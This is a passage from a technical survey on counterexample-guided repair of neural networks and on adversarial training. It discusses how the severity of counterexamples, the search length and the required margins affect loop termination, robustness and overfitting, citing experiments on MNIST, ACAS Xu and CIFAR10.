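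2. Each proposal satisfies the specification at all earlier counterexamples. If two proposals are very close together, the earlier one can't have failed badly at an input where the later one succeeds.
3. The severity of the returned counterexamples therefore shrinks towards zero. The worst severity is at most 1/α times as large, so it shrinks towards zero too, and the point that the proposals approach meets the specification.

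In the one-parameter model, this rule multiplies the remaining distance to θ = 1 by at most 1 − α in each round. Ten rounds are enough to bring θ within 0.001 of the solution when α = 1/2, but it can take 66 when α = 0.1. The rule guarantees that θ converges to 1, but not that the loop will stop. For example, a searcher that returns exactly half the worst severity produces θ = 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, which never reaches 1.

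A verifier can apply this rule without finding the worst input. Many verifiers use *branch and bound*, which splits the input set into pieces and computes an upper bound on the severity of any violation in each piece. Such a verifier can stop once the most severe counterexample it has found reaches half of the largest remaining bound. Boetius and colleagues tested only the two extremes and left other kinds of verifier to future work.

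All this is compatible with Jha and Seshia's theorem that minimal counterexamples don't extend what a loop can find, because their learner may propose any program, including deliberately wrong ones that extract information from the searcher. The learner in a repair loop always proposes the best model that fits its list, so it depends on the searcher to return useful counterexamples.

### Models whose worst inputs are corners

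For some simple models, the loop always ends after finitely many rounds if the verifier is optimal. Boetius and colleagues prove this first for models whose satisfaction function is linear in the input, such as linear regression, when the input set is a closed polytope. A linear function on a polytope takes its lowest value at a corner, so the optimal verifier can always return one of the polytope's finitely many corners. If it returns a corner already on the list of counterexamples, the current model satisfies the specification there. Since that corner is the worst input, the model satisfies the specification everywhere and the loop stops.

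The same holds for a single neuron with a ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, or a sigmoid activation, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. Here the input set must be a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. As one input increases and the others stay fixed, the neuron's output only rises or only falls. One can therefore move any worst input to a corner of the box, one coordinate at a time, without raising the satisfaction function, so that corner is also a worst input. The theorem assumes that the verifier picks a corner when several inputs are equally bad, which it can easily do with this procedure.

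The number of corners limits the number of rounds, but a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners. For a classifier that takes 784 pixels, the theorem alone allows up to 2⁷⁸⁴ counterexamples.

The loop is unnecessary when there are few corners. Boetius and colleagues repaired linear models that predict a key's position in a sorted database. Each requirement covers an interval of keys, so it has two corners, and they imposed the constraints at all corners from the start. When the maximum allowed error was 100 positions, 72% of the repaired models met the specification. Two existing loops reached 58% and 30%, though they were limited to two and five rounds. The direct method finds the best valid model whenever one exists, apart from a small tolerance for rounding, so no linear model could have met the bound in the other 28% of cases.

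### An unbounded input set

If the input set has no limits, even the most severe counterexamples can lead the loop away from the solution. Boetius and colleagues show this with a small ReLU network that has one parameter and must satisfy

max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) − 1 ≥ 0 for every real number x

The task cost is max(0, −θ), which is zero for every θ ≥ 0. None of these values is valid, because any x ≥ θ gives −1. The valid values are θ ≤ −1, and of these, θ = −1 has the lowest task cost.

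The learner starts at, say, θ = 0. Every x ≥ 0 has the same severity of 1, so the optimal verifier may return x = 0. The learner can satisfy the specification there by moving to θ = 1, which has no penalty, or to θ = −1, which has a penalty of 1, so it moves to θ = 1. The next counterexample is x = 1, the learner moves to θ = 2, and θ keeps increasing forever, even though the solution is θ = −1. If the inputs ended at 100, the loop would stop at θ = 101, where the specification holds for every input.

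The example extends to a network with two parameters, where some runs do end, and to a standard architecture with only one trained parameter. It is also less of a concern for gradient descent than it appears, because the satisfaction function is flat at the worst counterexamples, so gradient descent gets no direction from it and fails to fix even the first one.

### Networks with bounded inputs

Most specifications for neural networks have bounded input sets. For these, Boetius and colleagues could not prove whether the loop with an optimal verifier always ends or can run forever. The worst input can lie anywhere in the set and can move whenever the weights change, so the verifier may always find a new one. The argument that the loop can run forever also fails, because it relies on counterexamples moving off to infinity, which they cannot do in a bounded set.

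The proof by Harwood and colleagues covers part of this case, although they did not write it for neural networks. A network with continuous activations satisfies their conditions if its weights stay within fixed limits. An optimal verifier then makes the loop approach the best valid network, if the learner finds the best network for the stored counterexamples in every round. The proof only establishes convergence in the limit, so it doesn't settle whether the loop stops.

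The learner has to find a global optimum, which is difficult even in small problems and can't be expected of gradient descent on a large network. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) applies the same kind of loop, which Blankenship and Falk published in 1976, to choosing the measurements that best distinguish two models of an enzyme reaction. The original loop took 16,512 seconds, compared with 7 for a new algorithm, because the global optimum in the learner's step was very hard to find.

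In *Exact penalty methods with adaptive discretization for nonsmooth semi-infinite optimization*, Bigi and Tomassini (2026) require the learner to find only a stationary point, where no small change brings a first-order improvement. Their method multiplies the violation at stored constraints by a penalty weight, which rises as needed, and adds the result to the cost. They prove convergence to stationary points of the full problem if the penalty weight stays bounded or the limit satisfies a regularity condition. But they also assume that each constraint function is regular in the sense of Clarke, which roughly means that its kinks are convex, as in max(0, θ), rather than concave, as in −max(0, θ). A ReLU network can contain both kinds of kink, so their theorem doesn't cover such networks in general.

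Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, accept that their loop may run forever but argue that it ends with high probability. They rely on a theorem from learning theory that a finite number of samples is enough for learning in their setting. This is weak support for termination, because such theorems assume random samples from a fixed distribution and guarantee only a small error, while the loop trains on inputs picked by a solver and stops only when there are no violations. Zavatteri and colleagues leave a firmer result to future work.

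Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, also still say the loop has no general guarantee of terminating. They consider agents that act over many steps, where computing severity means simulating everything the agent does after a given starting state, and propose training a second network, a safety critic, to estimate severity instead. This adds another way for the loop to run forever. The critic may forget why the original agent was unsafe, and the agent may then return to its original weights to satisfy the updated critic. Keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data prevents this. They did not test the method.

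Restricting the weights to a finite grid guarantees that the process ends, as any finite set of candidates does, but it also changes the problem. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round the result, and it treats repair on a grid and repair with real-valued weights as separate problems. Developers should therefore state which of the two their tool solves.

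### Fewer rounds or faster rounds

Boetius and colleagues compared the two verifiers on four sets of repair problems. They ran the same program, ERAN, in both modes, so the only difference was when it stopped searching. Each search returned one counterexample, which the same learner then removed.

| Network | Repairs | Requirement | Success with optimal verifier | Success with early-exit verifier |
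|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit classifier | 50 | Keep the label of 25 images when each pixel changes by up to 0.03 | 96% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu aircraft control | 34 | Never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow | 82.5% | 100% |
| CollisionDetection, which predicts whether two particles collide | 100 | Keep the answer for ten inputs under changes of up to 0.05 | 90% | 90% |
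| First stage of a database index | 50 | Place each key at most one block away from the right one | 92% | 92% |

On the digit classifier and the aircraft networks, the optimal verifier needed fewer rounds, but the early-exit verifier took less total time. Each repair had a three-hour limit, and the optimal verifier succeeded less often on these networks because some of its runs reached that limit. On the two smaller kinds of network, the total times seldom differed by more than 30 seconds. For the database index, both verifiers took the same number of rounds.

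Severity made hardly any difference to the quality of the repaired models. The median accuracy on MNIST was 97.4% with the optimal verifier and 97.5% with the early-exit verifier. On CollisionDetection the figures were 89.8% and 90.2%.

A falsifier can sometimes find severe counterexamples without the computation an optimal search needs. Boetius and colleagues also ran loops that began with projected gradient descent from ten random starting points and switched to the early-exit verifier only when this search found nothing more. On MNIST, the gradient search was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier and could find more severe violations. The combination was fastest in 70% of the MNIST repairs. The early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%, and the optimal verifier alone was never fastest.

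On the aircraft networks, the gradient search generally failed to find counterexamples. Another falsifier, SpecAttack, was about ten times as fast on these networks as the early-exit verifier. It often reduced the number of repair rounds, but in some repairs it increased them, and in others the last verifier runs took longer on the networks it led to. Search speed and severity don't fully predict the total time, because some of the networks a repair loop produces are harder to verify than others.

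Saving rounds matters more when training is the slow step. Zavatteri and colleagues trained networks to rate how appropriate a household robot's actions are, and required that mopping the floor get the lowest rating when a child is close by. Each round restarted training from random weights, and the verifier returned up to 50 counterexamples. One run took 30 rounds, with 1,273 seconds of training and 11 seconds of verification. An optimal verifier that halved the number of rounds, with the same training time per round, would have saved time overall even if each search had taken 40 seconds instead of 0.4. In another run, with a larger network, verification took 5,772 seconds and training took 3,015, so a slower search would have been much harder to justify.

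Newer verifiers make early exit even faster. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a branch-and-bound search that starts with the parts of the input set where a violation seems likely. This search found counterexamples faster than a standard search order but took about as long when there were none. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) has the same aim but adds some randomness to the order, so that a second attempt can explore the tree differently. An optimal verifier gains less from a good order, because after finding a counterexample it still has to rule out a worse one.

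### Why the endless loop did not appear

No run in these experiments needed exceptionally many rounds, even with the early-exit verifier. Repairs failed either because they reached the time limit or because the learner couldn't fix the stored counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues leave open why the loop ends in practice.

The sequence 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 requires a verifier that always returns a mild violation, and nothing makes a real solver do that. If the verifier picked its counterexample uniformly at random from all the violations in the one-parameter model, the distance to θ = 1 would halve on average in each round. After ten rounds the average distance would be about 0.001. θ would approach the right value, but the loop might not stop, because a random choice almost never hits x = 1 exactly.

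The learner in the experiments also had to raise the satisfaction function to at least 0.0001 at every stored counterexample. That margin alone would end the one-parameter loop within 10,000 rounds. The proof that the loop is endless instead assumes a learner that stops exactly at zero.

Computers also store weights with finite precision. There are about a billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1, so the one-parameter loop would eventually end if the learner never returned to a rejected value. Finite precision can't explain why real repairs end so soon, because a network with thousands of weights has far too many possible settings to exhaust.

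The margin seems the strongest of these explanations, because it removes the exact stopping point that the endless sequence depends on. This remains a conjecture for real networks, because the experiments didn't vary the margin while keeping the verifier fixed. A single correction may also remove many neighbouring violations, which would shorten the loop with any verifier.

Results from related fields also suggest that endless loops are rare. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), loops that search for the worst constraint violation often come close to the optimum in very few rounds. The version it describes accepts a slightly invalid solution in order to finish, stopping as soon as the worst violation falls below a small threshold. Each round also adds a constraint to the learner's problem, which becomes a burden if the loop runs for long.

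### How later systems choose counterexamples

Several recent systems for training neural controllers make counterexamples more severe before training on them. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) starts from random points, moves them by gradient ascent towards larger violations and stores the results. *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses an exact verifier to find counterexamples across the whole domain, then moves each one to the worst violation nearby. *Hyperlyve*'s method takes less computation than searching for the single worst input, and because its starting points are already violations, the learner still has counterexamples to train on if the gradient search fails.

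Gradients can vanish or explode with some activation functions, so *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) adds two other searches for severe violations. One trains a network to generate them. The other, particle swarm optimisation, needs no gradients and moves a group of candidate inputs based on the best points found so far.

Other systems don't search for the worst input. The loop in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) adds random points near each counterexample the verifier returns, in the hope that the network will learn smooth behaviour there instead of memorising one input. The loop in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) divides the state space into ever smaller boxes and trains on the centres of those it can't verify. Training then includes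 mild violations as well as severe ones.

The clearest controlled comparisons come from repairing program proofs, where a candidate either passes the verifier or doesn't, and severity plays no part. *ExVerus* (2026) describes a test on 187 nearly correct proofs, each with one wrong invariant, a statement that must stay true every time a program loop repeats. The system repaired 106 of the proofs in a single attempt when given ten counterexamples and 100 when given one, so the other nine added little. That one counterexample was already a good filter, since candidate repairs that excluded it passed verification 71% of the time, compared with 25% for those that didn't.

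*Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) reports an experiment on 118 failed repairs in which only the source of the counterexamples changed, while the faulty program and error message stayed the same. With counterexamples from a specially trained generator instead of the baseline, the language model Sonnet-4.5 repaired 39.0% of the cases, up from 31.4%. DeepSeek-V4 rose from 11.9% to 19.5%, but Qwen3-Coder rose only from 13.6% to 15.3%, or about two more cases. The same counterexamples can help one model much more than another.

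## Severity in adversarial training

Adversarial training uses a falsifier to search for examples, so a worse violation than the one it finds may always exist. The training loss generally rises with severity, and a longer search usually finds a more severe change to the image. The severity of the training examples is therefore set mostly by choosing how hard to search.

### Danskin's theorem

For a single image, let g(θ, δ) be the loss of a network with parameters θ when the image changes by δ. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any allowed change can cause:

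φ(θ) = max over δ in S of g(θ, δ)

Training should lower φ, but it isn't obvious how to compute the slope of a function that contains a maximum. Danskin's theorem gives the slope under three conditions. The set S of allowed changes must be compact, which for pixel changes means closed and bounded. The loss must be differentiable in θ for every δ, and its gradient ∇g must be continuous in θ and δ together. The slope of φ in a direction h is then

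φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of h · ∇g(θ, δ)

where S*(θ) contains the changes that reach the highest loss. If only one change reaches it, the gradient of φ is simply the gradient of the loss at that change. The learner can then find the worst change, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary training step. If that gradient isn't zero, a small enough step lowers the worst-case loss.

A milder change has no such guarantee. Suppose the loss is max(0, θδ), with δ between −1 and 1, and the network is at θ = 1. The worst change is δ = 1, where the loss and its gradient are both 1, so a training step lowers both θ and the worst-case loss. At δ = −1 the loss and its gradient are both zero, so training on that change leaves θ where it is. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends the theorem to losses with kinks and also warns that a suboptimal change can give an update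 direction of zero and stop training.

Deep networks with approximate search break two of the conditions. First, the loss has kinks, which come from ReLU units and from max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of a group of values. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on a kink. Second, projected gradient descent finds local maxima, which may not be the worst changes in S. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is still the worst change within some smaller region, so the training step makes progress against attacks confined to that region. This result is weaker, because the worst-case loss over all of S may not fall.

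Their experiments suggest that the search gets close enough to the worst possible change. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. A much worse change could still exist in some isolated spot that the gradient searches did not reach.

### When two changes are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues also stated, as a corollary, that a step against the gradient at *any* worst change lowers φ, even if several changes tie for worst. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The original proof shows that moving along the gradient raises φ and concludes that moving the opposite way must lower it, but when changes tie, both directions can raise φ.

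When two changes to an image tie for the highest loss, training on only one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose the changes cause losses of 5 + θ₁ and 5 + θ₂ − θ₁, and both parameters are at 0, so the losses tie at 5. Training on the first change lowers θ₁. After a step of 0.1, the first loss is 4.9 but the second is 5.1, so the worst-case loss has risen. A smaller step would still raise it, but by less. Lowering θ₁ by 0.1 and θ₂ by 0.2 would have brought both losses to 4.9. Danskin's formula takes a maximum over all the tied changes, so a direction lowers the worst-case loss φ only if it lowers the loss at all of them.

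Exact ties may be rare, but near ties cause the same problem when the step is large enough. Mądry and colleagues were reassured to find that the losses at different local maxima were tightly clustered. But those maxima lay far apart in S, so the clustering also means that near ties are common. They did not measure whether the training steps for those maxima conflict, as the steps in the example do.

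Latorre and colleagues propose a correction, Danskin's Descent Direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as taking a finite set of worst-case examples and approximating the direction of steepest descent for all of them. On CIFAR10, training was more stable than with the standard method, and robustness rose faster early on. But the standard method did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain this. The flaw in the corollary, though real, does not seem to be what limits these networks.

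### How much search is enough

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) ran the most systematic test of search length in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained the same 36-million-parameter network on CIFAR10 with searches of 1 to 16 steps, in which no pixel could change by more than 8/255 of the brightness range. They then measured robust accuracy, the share of test images the network still labels correctly under attack, with a much stronger set of attacks than the one used in training.

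| Search steps in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 58.87% |

Without extra images, going from 4 steps to 8 added 2.14 points, from 8 to 10 added 0.75, and from 10 to 16 added 0.51. (The paper's text gives the first gain as 2.59 points, which doesn't match its table.) The last gain is only about twice the variation of 0.23 points across ten training runs of the ten-step network.

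Each search step needs about as much computation as the training update. Going from 4 steps to 16 therefore more than triples the computation, and it adds 3.4 points. Adding the extra images raised the ten-step result by 7.6 points. Gowal and colleagues reached 65.88%, a record at the time, by combining more data with a larger network and several other changes. Once the search is reasonably strong, the number and variety of images seem to matter more than strengthening each attack further.

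The measure of severity also matters. The usual search raises the training loss. Gowal and colleagues also tried raising the highest wrong score minus the correct score, which for a misclassified image is exactly the severity under the satisfaction function for digits described earlier. Networks trained this way were slightly more accurate than those trained with the usual search under a 40-step attack on the same quantity (54.72% versus 53.87%), but less accurate under the strongest attacks (48.79% versus 50.80%).

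Gowal and colleagues see signs of *gradient masking* here, meaning that the network has learned a loss surface on which a weak gradient-based search misses damaging changes that still exist. Training with a search that directly maximises severity can therefore produce a less robust network, at least when the learner still minimises a different loss.

### How close the search is to finishing

The number of steps is a crude measure of a search, because steps can be too small to get anywhere or so large that they overshoot. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, instead measure how much the loss could still rise from the current altered image x if its slope stayed the same:

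c(x) = max over x′ in the allowed set of (x′ − x) · ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. The value is never negative, and it is zero when no small allowed change would raise the loss to first order. When the limits apply to each pixel separately, a short formula gives the value without another search.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained networks with 20 search steps of different sizes. The networks whose searches converged best by this measure were the most robust, although the final search losses looked almost the same for all of them.

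They also found that convergence is easy in the first epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and harder later, so they suspected that the network was overfitting to strong attacks too early. Training with a single-step search for the first 20 of 120 epochs and the full search afterwards produced a more robust network than using the full search throughout.

Their method stops the search on each image once c(x) drops below a threshold, which falls linearly from 0.5 to zero by epoch 100. On a large network, this raised accuracy under a 20-step attack by 2.9 points over the result of Mądry and colleagues. The gain was only 0.5 points under the C&W attack, which Carlini and Wagner designed around a different loss, so most of the improvement was specific to attacks like those in training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.3% to 85.0%.

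A c of zero doesn't mean that the search has found the worst change. In the example with the loss max(0, θδ), c is zero at δ = −1, where the loss is flat and at its minimum. Wang and colleagues prove that their training converges, up to an error that depends on the search, but the proof assumes that the loss has a single smooth peak over the allowed changes. Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks in the loss of the networks they tested, so the proof doesn't cover networks like those.

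The saving in time is a firmer argument for starting with weak attacks. Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Amata*, raise the number of search steps steadily during training and shrink each step to match:

K(t) = K_min + (K_max − K_min) × t/T

where t is the current epoch and T the total number. A schedule from 2 steps to 10, for instance, uses 6 on average. They report similar or better robustness in a third to a half of the usual time. Their plots of the loss around an image also show why the schedule has to rise. By epoch 10, a two-step search could no longer find a strong attack.

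### Stopping just past the decision boundary

The schedules above end with the strongest search available. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, avoid the most severe counterexamples throughout training. Their method, friendly adversarial training, checks the network's answer during the search:

1. Run projected gradient descent as usual, for at most K steps.
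2. When the network first misclassifies the altered image, take τ more steps and stop.
3. If the network never misclassifies it, use the result of all K steps.

With τ = 0 the search stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, and with τ = K the method is ordinary adversarial training. The learner therefore gets a mild counterexample when the search finds one, and otherwise the closest thing to one that the search could reach.

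Zhang and colleagues argue that severe attacks push images too far into the regions of other classes. In a network they trained on two CIFAR10 classes, the internal representations of strongly altered images from the two classes overlapped heavily, while those of images from the early-stopped search stayed mostly separate. Training a model to separate overlapping groups may distort its decision boundary and cause errors on ordinary images.

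The method was tested on large CIFAR10 networks and compared with published results. All attacks in the table could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Training method | Unaltered images | 20-step attack | C&W attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Wang and colleagues | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Friendly, trained with changes up to 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
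| Friendly, trained with changes up to 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

With the same limit on changes, friendly training raised accuracy on unaltered images by two points and left robustness about the same. With twice the limit, it raised accuracy by about four points under the 20-step attack and two under C&W, while accuracy on unaltered images barely changed.

The gains were smaller over TRADES, a stronger method that trains the network to answer correctly on the original image and to give a similar answer on the altered one. Adding the friendly rule raised accuracy on unaltered images from 84.92% to 86.60%, but accuracy under the C&W attack fell from 54.47% to 54.29%. With the doubled limit it was 54.36%, so the rule did not improve robustness by this test.

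Zhang and colleagues also used a 100-step attack, which lowered the scores of their two friendly networks by less than a point compared with 20 steps. This rules out some weaknesses, but adding steps to the same attack is a limited test. Gowal and colleagues describe a network, trained by another method, that scored 71.08% against a 20-step attack and 60.63% against their stronger set of attacks. A difference of two or three points in a 20-step test is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

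The friendly rule also makes attacks stronger over time without a hand-designed schedule, because the search takes more steps to cross the boundary as the network becomes more robust. Many searches end early, which reduces computation. In tests with different values of τ, robustness levelled off beyond about 2 extra steps, while accuracy on unaltered images kept falling.

### Catastrophic overfitting

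A single-step search takes the least compute, but a network trained with it can fail completely against a multi-step attack. A large CIFAR10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way correctly labelled 90.3% of unaltered images and 95.1% of images altered by the single-step attack, but none of those altered by a 7-step attack.

The network did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones because the attack uses the correct label to compute its step, and a single step produces such a narrow set of patterns that the network can learn to recognise them. Mądry and colleagues call this label leaking.

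The single step also relies on the loss rising roughly linearly across the allowed changes. This is often true when the limit on changes is small, and one step finds nearly the same images as many steps. When the limit is larger, training can bend the loss surface so that the step lands on a harmless image. The training loss is then low because the search no longer finds severe violations, although they still exist. An early-exit verifier can have the same effect on the one-parameter loop.

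*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes *catastrophic overfitting* as a dramatic drop in robustness to multi-step attacks during training. Developers have tried to prevent it with random starting points, stronger noise, step sizes that adapt to the loss, and starting points saved from earlier epochs. Others add a penalty when the slope of the loss at an image differs from the slope at a random point nearby, which keeps the loss close to linear near the image.

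You and Lee leave the search alone and change what the learner does with the result. If f(x) is the list of scores that the network gives to the classes, they train on

L(f(x)) + (f(x + δ) − f(x)) · ∇L(f(x)) + ¼ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

The new loss is never less than the usual loss on the altered image. Its first term is the loss on the original image, and the second estimates how much the change δ adds to it. The third penalises any shift in the scores, even a harmless one, so a mild attack still trains the network to keep its output steady. You and Lee report that the new loss makes several single-step methods more robust without adding much training time. But the bound applies only to the change that the search found, so training can still leave a worse one uncorrected.

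The 33.48% robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' single-step network suggests a milder failure, but it would not reflect a collapse later in training, because they saved the version that did best against a 40-step attack on separate images. Developers who train with single steps can use the same check to detect a collapse as it happens, by running a multi-step attack on a small set of held-out images.

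### Robust overfitting

Strong search doesn't prevent a second failure, *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on new ones. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR10 network for 200 epochs with the standard method. It was most robust on test images at epoch 108, and the remaining 92 epochs made it less robust. Gowal and colleagues also found that doubling training from 200 to 400 epochs lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points. With extra images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered robust accuracy by 1.43 points.

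The search still finds damaging changes to the training images at this stage, but the network fits those images and their altered versions in ways that don't carry over to other images.

Wei and colleagues offer an explanation based on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck". Early in training, shared features lower the loss. Once the loss on altered images is low, the extra score for "truck" keeps it from falling further, so the network drops the feature in favour of ones that only cars have. The network then has fewer features to rely on and is easier to fool on new images.

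Their measurements fit this account. The overlap between the features the network used for different classes grew until the most robust epoch and shrank afterwards. Overfitting was mild when pixels could change by only 2/255 and worse at larger limits. The explanation also accounts for the success of soft labels, which might describe a picture as mostly car and partly truck. Wei and colleagues cite a rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR10 from 41% to 48% with such labels. This is good evidence that the two changes go together, though other kinds of memorisation could contribute.

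The simplest remedy is to use the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out images under attack. Averaging the weights over the course of training also helps. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, averaging added more than a percentage point of robust accuracy and kept it near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping time mattered less.

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) trace robust overfitting to the min-max formulation, in which the attacker raises the same loss that the learner lowers. They argue for giving the two different objectives. Different objectives are not enough by themselves. In the search for the highest wrong score, the attacker and learner also optimised different quantities, and the result was less robust.

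### Updates that go round in circles

A min-max loop can also fail to settle even when every slope is exact. The standard example is

min over x, max over y of xy

where x stands for the model and y for the attack. The solution is x = 0, because any other x gives the attacker something to exploit. Suppose both sides update at the same time with step size η:

x ← x − ηy
y ← y + ηx

The learner starts at x = 1 and the attacker at y = 0, with step size η = 0.1. The attacker first raises y, because x is positive. As y grows, the learner pushes x below zero, and the attacker then lowers y. The pair (x, y) circles the solution about once every 63 updates. Each update multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so the pair is about 37% further from the solution after one full turn. A smaller step slows this drift but doesn't stop it. If the two update in turn rather than simultaneously, the pair keeps circling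 at roughly the same distance.

The circling stops if the attacker finishes its search before each model update. Suppose y can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The worst y is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, so the learner is minimising |x|. With steps of 0.1, x goes from 1 to about 0 in ten updates and then stays within 0.1 of 0. Standard adversarial training is closer to this version because it runs a fresh search of many steps before every update. Methods that carry a perturbation over from earlier epochs and improve it by a single step are closer to the version where the attacker and learner move simultaneously.

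In neural networks, the closest direct evidence concerns forgetting. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to separate two groups of points in the plane. After epoch 116, its decision boundary fitted the altered points from that epoch but made more errors on those from epoch 115. This shows that fixing the latest violations can bring back earlier ones, which the inductive-synthesis loop prevents by storing every counterexample. It doesn't prove that the network was cycling, since the boundary could also have been drifting.

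MemLoss, a method from Mahdi and colleagues, keeps the altered images from the last few epochs and adds a loss term for them, giving more weight to those the current network gets wrong. Reusing these images requires no new search, but they may be less severe for the current network than for the earlier version they were designed to fool. The researchers report better accuracy on unaltered images than existing methods and strong robustness on CIFAR10 and two other datasets.

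### When severe examples help and when they hurt

A severe example is useful only if the network can learn from it. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks could learn to classify unaltered images accurately, but gave every image the same label when trained against multi-step attacks. Larger networks learned from the same attacks. The severity of counterexamples should therefore suit the model's capacity, and if training stalls on the worst ones, it may be better to try a larger model before improving the search for counterexamples.

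The same thing happens when the allowed changes become too large. Zhang and colleagues trained a medium-sized network on CIFAR10 with increasing limits on the size of the changes. With the standard method, robustness first rose a little, then fell sharply once the limit passed about 0.06, or 15/255. Networks trained on milder counterexamples tolerated larger limits, but their robustness also fell beyond 0.09 when the search continued three steps past the boundary.

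*Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) shows that, for some perturbations large enough to see, adversarial training on too few examples can leave a classifier less robust than ordinary training would. With enough data, adversarial training helps. These results may not extend to the tiny pixel changes in most of these experiments.

For a network with enough capacity and data, the evidence favours a search that is weak at first and strong later. Starting weak saves computation and seems to do no harm. Later, the search has to be strong enough that the network can't defeat it by distorting the loss surface, which took roughly eight to ten steps on CIFAR10. Beyond that, more severe examples brought small gains, and further training on them could make the network less robust on new images.

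## The margin demanded when a violation is fixed

The designer of a loop chooses how to search and also sets the required margin, the amount above zero that each correction must reach. Any positive margin ends the one-parameter loop that could otherwise stay below one half forever.

In that model, which requires θ ≥ x for every x between 0 and 1, a learner with margin m moves θ to x + m when the searcher returns x. Every violation x is larger than the current θ, so each round raises θ by more than m. Once θ reaches 1 there are no violations left, so the loop needs at most 1/m rounds, rounded up. No counterexample is larger than 1, so θ ends at 1 + m at most.

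If m = 0.1 and the searcher always returns a violation only 0.001 above θ, the learner moves to 0.101, then 0.202, then 0.303, and the loop ends after ten rounds at θ = 1.01. A searcher that returns the most severe counterexample, x = 1, ends the loop in one round at θ = 1.1, but the overshoot is 0.1 instead of 0.01. With m = 0.01, the overshoot is at most 0.01, but the loop can take 100 rounds.

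### Why counterexamples stay apart

The same reasoning works for models with many inputs and parameters. Suppose that, for every model the learner proposes, the satisfaction function f changes by at most L for each unit the input moves. Suppose also that the learner meets the margin m at every stored counterexample.

1. At each stored counterexample xᵢ, the current model has f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ m.
2. At a new counterexample x, it has f(θ, x) < 0.
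3. The function therefore differs by more than m between the two inputs, so they must lie more than m/L apart.

All the counterexamples are thus more than m/L from one another, and a bounded set has room for only finitely many such points. To count them, take a box with d inputs that each run from 0 to 1, and measure distance by the largest difference in any one input. Cut each side of the box into ⌈L/m⌉ equal pieces. Two points in the same small cell are at most m/L apart, so each cell contains at most one counterexample, and the loop ends after at most

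⌈L/m⌉ᵈ

rounds. For d = 1 and L = 1, this is the ⌈1/m⌉ of the one-parameter model. The count holds for any searcher that returns only true violations, including a falsifier.

If m/L is 0.1, the limit is 10 rounds for one input, 100 for two and 10 billion for ten. Some loops do need a number of rounds that grows this way. Suppose the learner can choose any function with a slope of at most L, and lower outputs score better on the task. The best function then equals m at each stored point and falls away from it with slope L. Each correction therefore fixes only the inputs within m/L of the stored point, which form a cube with sides of 2m/L. Covering the whole box takes at least (L/2m)ᵈ corrections, whichever violations the searcher returns. If m/L is 0.1, that is 5 corrections for one input and almost 9.8 million for ten.

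A model with few parameters can't fix its failures one spot at a time like this, so the argument works better when applied to its parameters. Suppose f changes by at most K per unit change in the parameters. If the learner proposes θ and later θ′, then f reaches m under θ′ at an input where it was below zero under θ, so the two proposals are more than m/K apart. With p parameters, each between 0 and 1, the loop makes at most ⌈K/m⌉ᵖ proposals, however many inputs there are.

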